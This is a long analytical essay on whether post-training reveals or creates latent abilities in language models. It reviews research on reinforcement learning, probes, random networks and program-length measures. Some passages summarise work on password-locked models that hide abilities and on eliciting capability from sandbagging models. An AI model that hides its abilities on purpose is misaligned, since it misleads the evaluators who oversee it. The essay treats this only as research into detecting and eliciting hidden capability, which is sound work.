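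To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read every solution that reached the right answer on school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was soundly reasoned. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest problems from the 2024 AIME competition, leaving aside one unclear case. In programming, a solution had to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck.

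The totals could still hide some newly solvable problems among a larger number of lost ones, just as the 20-point gain from the hint hid 10 losses. Yue and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy problem by problem and report that the training did not enable the models to solve new problems. They conclude that it mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They report that *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

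The most direct reply is that the training was too short. Researchers at NVIDIA argued this in 2025 in support of ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps. They reported tasks that the trained model solved but the base model failed, no matter how many attempts they gave it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence both that reinforcement learning reveals existing abilities and that it builds new ones. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the base model pick tokens at random, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so correct solutions were not rare before training. In another experiment, the researchers restarted training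 after progress had apparently stopped and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with marking that was lenient about format. They see this as a modest improvement in reasoning, but average accuracy could also have risen because existing solutions became more frequent.

The order of the training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model when the training problems follow a planned sequence, called a curriculum.

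Another way to settle the matter would be to define the limit of a model's ability exactly, as *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) does for agents. It defines an agent's boundary as the set of problems the agent would solve at least once in unlimited attempts, given a fixed number of rounds of interaction. Training *expands* the boundary if the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the base agent can't solve in any number of attempts. Training improves *efficiency* if both can solve a problem but the trained agent does so more reliably on a single attempt.

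This separates the two claims clearly, but allowing unlimited attempts creates a problem. A language model normally assigns some probability, however small, to every token, and therefore to every text of limited length. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write any proof that fits in its output, but so would a program that picks tokens at random. The boundary would then include nearly everything, and no training could expand it.

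A model's chance of writing some text can be exactly zero if the program that chooses its tokens never considers unlikely ones. For example, Yue and colleagues' program considered only the most probable tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability. The boundary between possible and impossible text then depends on that 95%, which is a setting of the program rather than something the model learned.

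### Having the parts without the whole

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to the dispute depends on the base model. Some models already produce complete solutions occasionally. Others can carry out each step but never put the steps together, and still others can't carry out some of the steps. Reinforcement learning may do something different in each case.

In the coat problem, a model may be able to work out that three quarters of the old price is left, and to divide 24 by three quarters when asked, yet never do one after the other. If training gets it to combine the two steps, it has gained something, even though it could already do each one. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with this structure. They first taught models separate functions such as f and g, without showing them the combination f(g(x)). They then used reinforcement learning to teach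 the models to combine functions, and the models could apply this skill to new combinations.

However, a model that can do each step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some could carry out each step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that earn a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, and training gives it 800 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of ever earning a reward for that problem. When Qu first trained the models on a modest number of examples that combined the steps, so that they occasionally succeeded, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

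This helps to explain why careful studies disagree. Qu cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning mostly made existing answers more frequent. Reinforcement learning applied directly to partly trained models also raised their scores over many attempts. A researcher who studied only one starting point might generalize from it.

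Qu's categories depend on measurements that can be wrong. Over many attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck. A model may also fail a test of one step despite having the skill, because it doesn't recognise the step in the form the tester chose. If a model solves whole problems but fails on the steps, Qu first questions the list of steps, since the model may be using another method or have memorised the answers.

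### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, avoid the difficulty with unlimited attempts by considering only the behaviours a model can produce with limited resources. They call this set the model's *accessible support*. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in the set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set. These correspond to revealing and building an ability.

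They start from a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Write p₀(y) for the original probability of a response y, R(y) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of the training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and right answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong ones earn 0. If β is 1, ideal training raises the share of right answers only to 2.7%. If β is 0.2, the share rises to 60%, and if β is 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. Training can turn a rare success into a routine one, and a small change in β can make the improvement look sudden. But the formula multiplies the original probability, so a response whose original probability is zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

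Training a model to imitate examples can have the same effect as training it with rewards, so Li and Liu object to the view that imitation only brings out abilities and reinforcement learning discovers them. The effect depends on where the examples or rewarded attempts come from. A developer who trains a model to imitate its own rare successes makes existing behaviour more frequent. If the examples come from a much stronger model, imitation may teach the weaker model something it could not have produced.

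Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

- In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary use, and training makes it more dependable. Following a format is a typical case.
- In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated attempts. All 29 of the Qwen model's problems belong here.
- In *barrier-crossing discovery*, success requires a series of unlikely steps, and ordinary attempts almost always break down along the way.
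- In the *unsupported* regime, the model gives the behaviour no chance at all, so training needs new information or a different learning process.

The difference between a tail and a barrier can be large in practice. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right once in ten attempts. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion. But if a program checks every step and keeps the correct ones, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or about a hundred in total. The weights are the same in both cases, but the checks make the solution reachable by adding information about which steps to keep. Li and Liu therefore credit such discoveries to the whole system, not the reward alone.

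With enough attempts, though, a model could get past even this barrier, because success is very unlikely but not impossible. Li and Liu accept that their regions depend on the base model, the way the program picks tokens, how success is judged and the computing available, so they are not fixed properties of a task. They also say that accessible support is a diagnostic concept with no unique measure.

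A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. Suppose training then makes it succeed every time. A tester limited to 10 attempts would probably say the training created the ability, while one allowed 5,000 would say it elicited an existing one. By Li and Liu's definitions, both are right as long as each states the number of attempts allowed.

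## Whether latent ability names one thing

The number of attempts a tester allows can decide whether a model counts as having a latent ability, and the same might be true of every other kind of help. In that case "this model has a latent ability to solve coat problems" would be like "the station is nearby", which we can't judge until we know whether the speaker is walking or driving. The argument for this view is short:

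1. Different interventions lead to different answers about the same weights.
2. No intervention is neutral, so there is none whose answer settles the matter.
3. So a claim that a model has a latent ability is incomplete until somebody names the intervention.

*Realists* about latent ability disagree. They think an ability is a feature of the weights, that its presence or absence doesn't depend on how anyone tries to detect it, and that interventions are only better or worse ways of finding it.

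### When methods disagree

Suppose a model solves coat problems in only one of a thousand attempts when asked directly. It solves half of the problems with a prompt that took a week to find, and nearly all of them after training on twenty examples. These results all concern the same starting weights, and someone could cite them for or against a latent ability. Similarly, David Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he had the necessary anatomy, but not in the sense that he had learned the language.

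Even two kinds of fine-tuning can give different estimates of latent ability. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compares small language models that differed clearly in how well they predicted new text. When only the output layers were trained, the models scored 37.7 to 41.4 on GLUE, a set of language tests, and these scores correlated moderately with how well the models had predicted text. When all the weights were trained, the scores were 50.0 to 53.1 and barely correlated with it. A tester who used only full fine-tuning might conclude that the models had learned about the same amount before fine-tuning.

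A realist can reply that instruments often disagree about a single thing. A laboratory balance registers a feather and a kitchen scale doesn't, but this doesn't mean there are two kinds of weight. A failed test is weak evidence that an ability is missing, while a successful one is much stronger evidence that it is there. By this reasoning, the model had the ability to solve coat problems all along, and plain questions usually failed to reveal it.

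Counting an ability as latent whenever at least one intervention brings it out is too permissive, because some interventions can bring out almost any ability.

### Abilities in untrained networks

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) starts with a network with random weights and never changes them. A search program switches off some of the connections, and the rest form a *subnetwork*. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures to classify, subnetworks of large enough random networks did as well as a network with learned weights.

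Shen, Yao and colleagues did much the same with translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They built every layer of their model from the same random weights, switching off different connections in each. With an input layer from a trained model, the resulting subnetworks scored 98% and 92% as high as trained transformers on two translation tests.

Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose we have four random weights, 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. We can get a total of 0.3 by keeping the 0.7 and the −0.4, or 0.9 by keeping the 0.7 and the 0.2. Four weights give 16 possible selections and twenty give more than a million, so with enough random weights some selection will come close to almost any total. A large random network therefore contains a subnetwork that translates well, and presumably others that translate badly in every possible way. It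 contains them in the sense that a dictionary contains every unwritten sonnet. The information about translation comes from the selection, which takes up to one bit per connection to specify.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports a less extreme case. Training changed only the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into tokens. The layers in between kept their random weights. The models learned all four algorithmic tasks in the test perfectly, and sometimes did better than fully trained networks of an older design. One task was addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Training arranged the numbers in a circle in the input layer, which is a large part of the solution. The random layers still had to combine the numbers, but it would be strange to say that an untrained transformer has a latent ability to do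 this addition.

Allowing only prompts does not avoid the problem. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a completely random transformer reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard statistical method for predicting values from examples. The method averages the known values y₁ to yₙ, giving larger weights w to examples that are closer to the new case:

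prediction = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If two kilos of apples cost £4 and four kilos cost £8, we might estimate the price of two and a half kilos by averaging the two prices, with three times as much weight on the nearer example. This gives (3 × £4 + 1 × £8) / 4 = £5. An attention layer already computes a weighted average of this general kind. Training therefore has nothing to contribute, because the method comes from the transformer's design and the examples from the prompt.

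Realists will want to exclude interventions that supply the ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) does this informally. It defines a model as *exhibiting* an ability if it responds well to a representative range of inputs, and as *possessing* the ability if it would exhibit it with some "reasonable" prompt. For translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

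Most people would agree about the dictionary, but the definition rules out prompts that provide the ability, so it relies on the distinction between revealing and building that latent ability was meant to explain. A realist needs an independent way to measure how much an intervention contributes. One candidate is the length of the shortest program that turns the model's failure into success, and interpretability researchers have tried another.

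### Whether a probe finds information or learns the task

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, a probe might use a word's activations to classify it as a noun or a verb. Success suggests that the model has recorded parts of speech, but the probe has weights too and may have learned the distinction during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give each distinct word a random label, so that "coat" might always be type 3 and "price" always type 1. Knowledge of grammar can't help with these labels, so they attribute success on this *control task* to the probe. They then calculate

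selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes identify 97% of parts of speech, but one gets 92% of the random labels right and the other 70%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 5 points for the first probe and 27 for the second, so the second probe's success on the real task is better evidence about the model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, simple linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more complex ones and were more selective. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

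*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the control task itself assumes that nothing in the activations helps with random labels. But the random label depends on which word it is, and activations usually contain a good deal of information about the word, so a high score on the control task may come partly from the model. The paper's method, which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it look like the least selective method in the paper, although the other results pointed the opposite way.

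A good control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes use a model's activations at some point in its written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often from early points than from late ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far the reasoning has got. For one control, the researchers shuffled the outcomes among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they had evidently detected something besides position. The average margins were 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

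The same worry arises when researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They match each step of the algorithm with some part of the activations, copy that part from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as they like. Even language models with random weights got a perfect score on this check when the task was to complete sentences such as "Tom and Anna went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to".

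However, as training went on, simpler matching was enough for a perfect score. Training had therefore made a measurable change that the score alone didn't reveal. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a matching to allow. Someone testing for latent abilities can similarly compare how much of the same kind of help a trained model and a random one need. If the trained model needs much less, its weights contributed something, but the comparison doesn't determine how little help it must need before we say that it had the ability.

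### Looking for a neutral test

Even a test that simply asks the model questions, adding nothing, requires choices about which questions to ask, how to extract the answer from the model's reply, and how to mark it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares how two cybersecurity benchmarks rank the same ten models on scoring software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. It uses *Kendall's τ*, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two benchmarks agreed only weakly, with a τ of 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, and they also differed in how they extracted and marked answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) finds that drawing 1,000 questions in different ways changed the order of models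 and sometimes which one a user would select.

A plain question also favours models that happen to have been trained on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that some model families seem better than others only because their developers trained them more on tasks like those in the test. When they gave every model the same relevant training first, most of the abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models no longer seemed to.

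The realist's best reply is that science doesn't need a neutral instrument. A mercury thermometer is no more authoritative than an electrical one. If many instruments that work in different ways agree, the simplest explanation is that they respond to the same thing. The realist therefore needs evidence that different ways of bringing out an ability agree more than we would expect if they didn't respond to the same thing.

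### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues created models with hidden abilities to test whether other methods would reveal them. They trained each model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and like a much weaker one when it didn't. One model wrote good programs when given the password, but otherwise wrote programs like those of a model with about a seventh as many weights. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password in tasks including programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in programs.

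Fine-tuning usually worked well. When the answers were long, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, and could unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. After training on examples from a mediocre model, the locked model performed better than that model but worse than it did with the password. When the researchers could recognise good answers but had only poor examples, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance unless the examples were too poor.

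A single example can't teach a model to program, and a student model that outperforms its teacher must have got some of its skill elsewhere. The password, the examples and the rewards all seem to have drawn on the same ability. We would also naturally say that a tester who tried only plain questions was wrong about the locked model, which implies that there was a fact about what the model could do.

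A critic can accept all this. The researchers know that the locked model has the ability because it succeeds with the password, and the password is a named intervention. The tester's mistake was to assume that because plain questions had failed, every other intervention would fail too. Greenblatt and colleagues also define having an ability in terms of prompts alone, and acknowledge that this leaves out abilities that easy fine-tuning could bring out. And a skill that researchers have locked may be unusually well preserved, whereas a method that a model half learned from its training text might not exist in a single form that every intervention could reveal.

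Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied abilities that no one had deliberately hidden. They trained five small image-generating models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Some models could produce these after about 8,000 training steps, while others kept failing.

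The researchers also tested saved copies of the models from earlier in training. In one method they added a component for "blue" to the model's activations. In another they asked for a stronger blue than usual in the request. Both methods began to work at around 6,000 training steps in all five models. A third method, which replaced the part of the model that processes requests with the same part from the end of training, began to work at about the same time.

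This is better evidence for realism than a high score from any one method. If each intervention built the ability, or measured something different, they would have no obvious reason to start working at the same time. But the first two methods are closely related, since both push the model further towards blue, so their agreement is less surprising. Replacing part of the model is a more independent check. Park and colleagues also found a hidden ability in a model trained on photographs of faces. The model never produced women with hats on request, but it did when they altered its activations. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from artificial data with a very simple structure.

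### Giving every model the same training

The largest study of agreement compares different models rather than interventions on one model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights, on 24 benchmarks. They then repeated the tests after training an adapter for each model on each benchmark's training questions. For each of these 1,464 fine-tuned models, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate questions.

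With plain questions, the rankings from different benchmarks had an average τ of 0.52, so two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After the training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the first *principal component* of the scores, which is the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for 70% of the variation with plain questions and 86% after training, or 93% among Qwen models alone. They conclude that one latent factor dominates what they call a model's potential.

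Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning uncovered this agreement rather than created it. Base models' ability to predict ordinary text *before* fine-tuning correlated well with their rankings afterwards (average τ of 0.78). The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions, which the researchers attribute to the effect of that training on text prediction. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning during the test, without separate training examples, also makes models rank similarly on two sets of mathematics problems where their rankings had differed.

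However, two interventions could each make benchmarks agree, yet produce rankings that differ from each other. The critic's argument is about disagreement between interventions, so comparing benchmarks under one intervention doesn't answer it directly.

The wide range of models also makes agreement more likely. If we ranked 61 people, from toddlers to professional athletes, on running, lifting and jumping, the rankings would agree closely, even though running and lifting are different abilities. The first component in Zhang and colleagues' results rises with the computing power used in the original training, as we would expect if it mostly separates large models from small ones. Rankings can also conflict when one component dominates. In the cybersecurity study, the first component explained 95% of the variation, even though the models' rankings differed so much between similar tasks.

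A single factor, if there is one, would be too general to be what most people mean by a latent ability. It might predict which of two models will be better at coat problems after the same lesson, but not whether either could solve them beforehand. The study supports the existence of a stable general capacity to benefit from training, and it shows that identical fine-tuning is a good way to compare models. It is much weaker evidence that "latent ability" refers to one thing in a particular model.

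### One concept for every measurement

Physicists argued about a similar question a century ago. Percy Bridgman kept producing pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this was one reason he came to think that a concept means no more than the operations we use to measure it. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon with light, so Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts of length and should have two names.

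Applied to language models, this view implies the critic's conclusion that success with a prompt and success after fine-tuning are two abilities. But the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's caution would lead to an endless number of concepts of length and temperature, when science aims for a simple and unified account. Similarly, if every wording of a prompt defined its own ability, knowing that a model can solve coat problems with one prompt would give us no information about whether it can solve them with another.

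Strict operationalism also makes it pointless to ask whether a test is valid because, as the philosopher Donald Gillies noted, a method that defines a concept measures it correctly by definition. Yet testers do ask whether a benchmark measures mathematical ability, and they sometimes find that it instead measures whether the model put its answer in the expected place.

Bridgman accepted that scientists could use one name for two operations if the operations gave the same numbers wherever both were possible. He considered this a practical convenience and doubted that agreement showed the operations measured the same thing. Two unrelated quantities might happen to agree over a limited range.

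Besides checking whether instruments agree, we can check a measurement against ordinary experience. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for any thermometer of the time, by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected, from ordinary experience of how fires heat things, that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red, so its melting point couldn't be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied.

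We can reject a latent ability to translate in a random network for a similar reason. The ability to translate comes from contact with languages, and no language has shaped the random weights. Greenblatt and colleagues also know how their models acquired the skill that the password unlocks. A concept of ability that includes how the ability was acquired has more content than any single test, and it gives a realist some grounds for calling a test misleading.

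### What realism about a latent variable requires

Psychologists have a more exact version of the dispute. They often explain people's scores on many questions with a *latent variable*, such as intelligence, that nobody observes directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that this makes sense only if the variable exists independently of the test and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

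They reject operationalism using the example of a test with three questions, *a*, *b* and *c*. If every set of questions defined its own variable, *a* and *b* together would measure one thing and *b* and *c* another. No test of three questions could then measure a single thing, and it would make no sense to give different people different questions and compare their results. They add that an estimate can be mistaken only if there is a true value.

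Data that fit a theory about a latent variable don't prove that the variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of people who toss several coins, with each head counting as a correct answer. The results fit a standard model of ability perfectly, although nobody has any skill at tossing heads.

Principal components are even weaker evidence. Borsboom (2006) points out that a component is a summary computed from the scores, much like a total. It therefore can't be what caused them. Socioeconomic status is a familiar example. It goes up when someone gets a pay rise, but it doesn't cause the pay rise. Zhang and colleagues' first component may well reflect a real common cause, but the share of variation it explains isn't enough to show this.

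Borsboom and colleagues' main warning is that a variable can explain why Einstein scored higher than John without explaining how Einstein arrived at his answers. They contrast intelligence with height. We can say that Einstein would have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller, because platform shoes would have the same effect on his reach as being taller. We have no equivalent intervention for intelligence. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later argued that a latent variable must act within individuals to be a cause at all, and Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out how much latent-variable explanations assume.

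To check whether a pattern found across people also holds within one person, psychologists would have to ask that person the same questions many times, with what Borsboom and colleagues describe as brainwashing in between. Researchers can do this with a frozen model by clearing its context before each repetition. They can also alter a single model's weights or activations and see how its answers change, as Park and colleagues did. A realist about language models can therefore look for the kind of evidence that psychologists lack, and has less justification for relying on differences between models.

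### Results that would favour each side

Suppose a model's ability to solve coat problems is a single quantity θ, and each method succeeds whenever θ is at least some level c. Sensitive methods have a low c. Methods can then disagree about many models, but only in an orderly way. If a prompt succeeds with model A and fails with model B, A must have the higher θ, so no other method should succeed with B and fail with A. These results would break the pattern:

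| | Prompt search | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Succeeds | Fails |
| Model B | Fails | Succeeds |

The top row requires A's θ to be below the level for fine-tuning, and the bottom row requires B's to be at or above it, so B has more of the ability. The column for prompts implies that A has more. If both results held up over many attempts and many pairs of models, they would strongly support the critic, because no single quantity can produce both.

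Rosati and colleagues came close to producing such a reversal. They modified a model that had already learned the sensitive biology, and it then learned more slowly than a model that hadn't. A realist can fairly reply that the speed of learning is a bad measure of ability. But if realists discard every method whose results conflict with the rest, the remaining methods will agree whether or not latent ability is one thing. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. That was sensible for comparing potential, but a test of realism should include such failures or exclude them by a rule set in advance.

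The most convincing result for the realist would be that methods with little in common succeed and fail on the same problems. Cui and Sachan's finding that the problems examples could not help with also had the highest losses in fine-tuning suggests such agreement, although their two measures were not independent. The case would be stronger if prompts, changes to activations and light fine-tuning all began to work at the same point in a language model's training, and all failed on models that had never been trained on the material. If disabling one inner component then stopped every method from working, that component would be a good candidate for what "latent ability" names.

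Some abilities may pass these tests while others fail. Most parts of a programming skill locked behind a password probably still work, so any method that gets past the lock will bring out the whole skill. On coat problems, one model may be able to divide but never use the fact that the new price is three quarters of the old one, while another may use that fact but divide badly. A prompt about the old price would help the first model and practice at division would help the second, so the question of which has more latent ability would have no single answer.

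## Defining ability relative to a class of interventions

If prompts and fine-tuning can rank the same models differently, one remedy is to write the method into the definition. An *intervention class* is a stated set of permitted interventions with a stated budget. One class might be "any prompt under 1,000 words", and a wider one "any prompt under 1,000 words, with or without fine-tuning on up to twenty examples". A model's ability at a task, relative to a class, is the best score that any permitted intervention achieves. For a model M, a task T and a class K,

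ability(M, T, K) = the highest value of score(M, T, i) for any intervention i in K

Suppose a model solves 5% of coat problems when a tester just asks, 50% with the best prompt under 1,000 words, and 95% with the best combination of a prompt and twenty training examples. On this definition, the model has three abilities at the same task, one for each class of interventions, and they don't conflict.

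Ability in this sense can't fall as the class of interventions widens. A tester who is also allowed to fine-tune can still use the prompt that scored 50%, so the best score in the wider class is at least 50%. An intervention can hurt performance, like the hint that made a model fail 10 problems it had otherwise solved, but the tester doesn't have to use it.

Latent ability is then the difference between a model's scores in two classes. The model above has 45 points of latent ability between plain requests and prompts, and another 45 between prompts and light fine-tuning. Unlike ability, this gap can shrink when a class widens. If the tester starts from the best prompt instead of a plain request, the gap to light fine-tuning drops from 90 points to 45, although the model is the same.

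The tester has to use the same intervention for all the questions, including new ones, because a separate prompt for each question could contain the answer. The tester also has to state whether the class permits a program that does part of the calculation before the model receives the question.

### When neither model is abler

Two models can change places when the class changes:

| | Best prompt | Best prompt or fine-tuning | Gap |
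|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

B is more able than A when the tester can only write prompts, and A is more able than B when the tester can fine-tune, so neither is more able without qualification. A company that only writes prompts would do better with B, and one that plans to fine-tune would do better with A. C is worse than both in both classes, so it is the least able of the three for anyone interested only in these classes. C has as much latent ability as A despite its lower scores, so a large gap doesn't imply a high score.

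A tester's score reflects only the best intervention she has tried, so it is a lower bound on the model's ability relative to the class. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies models that underperform because of their instructions or training. Its method, which alters selected parts of the attention layers, did better on one Mistral model with four example answers than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. A tester whose class included any use of sixteen examples, but who tried only full fine-tuning, would have underestimated that model's ability. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) treats observed performance as an inner bound that better methods push outwards, and suggests reporting the gap between this and an outer bound. Because a tester can be wrong in this way, the relative definition is not a form of operationalism.

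A class can also be too wide to be useful. If it permits any change to the weights, a tester can overwrite one model with another of the same design. Every model of that design, including one with random weights, then has the same ability at every task. This is correct but uninformative, because the intervention supplies the whole ability. We need a measure of how much an intervention supplies, so that we can exclude such cases without simply declaring them unreasonable.

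### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly everything it knows in its original training, while later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Other researchers had supported it by showing that a model needs only a few examples, a few changed weights or a well-designed prompt to do a new task. These findings were hard to compare because examples, weights and prompts were counted in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three kinds of help as computer programs and measure their length in bits.

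In their framework, a task is a range of questions, each with some probability, and a rule for scoring answers. A program P receives a question and the model's weights, and produces an answer. The *conditional task complexity* is the length of the shortest program whose average score reaches a target δ:

C(T, δ | M) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P with M) ≥ δ

A model is *(b, δ)-adaptable* to a task if C(T, δ | M) ≤ b. For example, it is (8,000, 90%)-adaptable to coat problems if a program of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) is enough to make it solve 90% of them.

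Under the relative definition, all programs of at most b bits form an intervention class, and a model is (b, δ)-adaptable when its ability relative to that class is at least δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fix the score and ask how little help the model needs to reach it, rather than fixing the help and asking for the best score.

Their programs come in three kinds. The first stores a prompt and places it before every question. The second stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then has it answer. The third stores the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits each. The researchers compress the prompts and examples using the model's predictions, as Alice did with her answers. They then add the length of the Python script that implements the program.

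A common scale can show that a change that seemed small is comparatively large. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, that would be three billion bits. The largest training set in the study takes up about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the training is about a hundredth as long.

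### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two versions of Olmo3, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. On their own, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits, raised it to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do much better.

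The script probably made up much of the shortest program. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script for using a prompt is 3,704 bits long. If the 4,358-bit program was of this kind, it had room for a compressed prompt of about 82 bytes. Results were similar in translation, where a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

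The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. The best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after the original training, but reaching 67.6% took a program of about five million bits. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. SmolLM3's score after its original training levelled off only at 50 billion bits, about 6.2 gigabytes.

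Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that the original training makes strong performance possible, and later training makes it reachable with only a short program. The first half of the evidence fits this well, because five million bits is tiny compared with the terabytes of text in the original training. The flat curve after later training is weaker evidence. A model needs less help with anything it has just practised, whether the practice revealed an ability or built one, and talkie would also need shorter programs for Python after its fine-tuning. The researchers point out that the later training included practice material for GSM8K.

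### What program length leaves out

No general method can calculate conditional task complexity. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Any program that works gives an upper bound, so Olmo3-32B needs at most 4,358 bits to reach 72.2%, and the true minimum may be far lower.

The 1.1% for random weights also depends on which methods the researchers tried. A program of about 112 billion bits could contain a trained Olmo3-7B and overwrite the random weights with it, which would score at least as well as the trained model. A random network can therefore be made to do whatever a trained one can, and the two differ in how many bits that takes. Comparing the bits needed answers the puzzle about translation in random networks better than banning unreasonable interventions does.

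Programs containing adapters were always the longest in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results, but the 208-bit update found by Morris and colleagues suggests that some of these bounds on program length are loose. Morris and colleagues used a different model and trained it with rewards. The same approach might yield shorter programs for Olmo3 than any in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study.

Finding that update took far more resources than storing it. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random starting points each. A single GSM8K run involved 90,000 attempted solutions, so the search took about 1.9 million attempts if every run was that size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the procedure that produces it.

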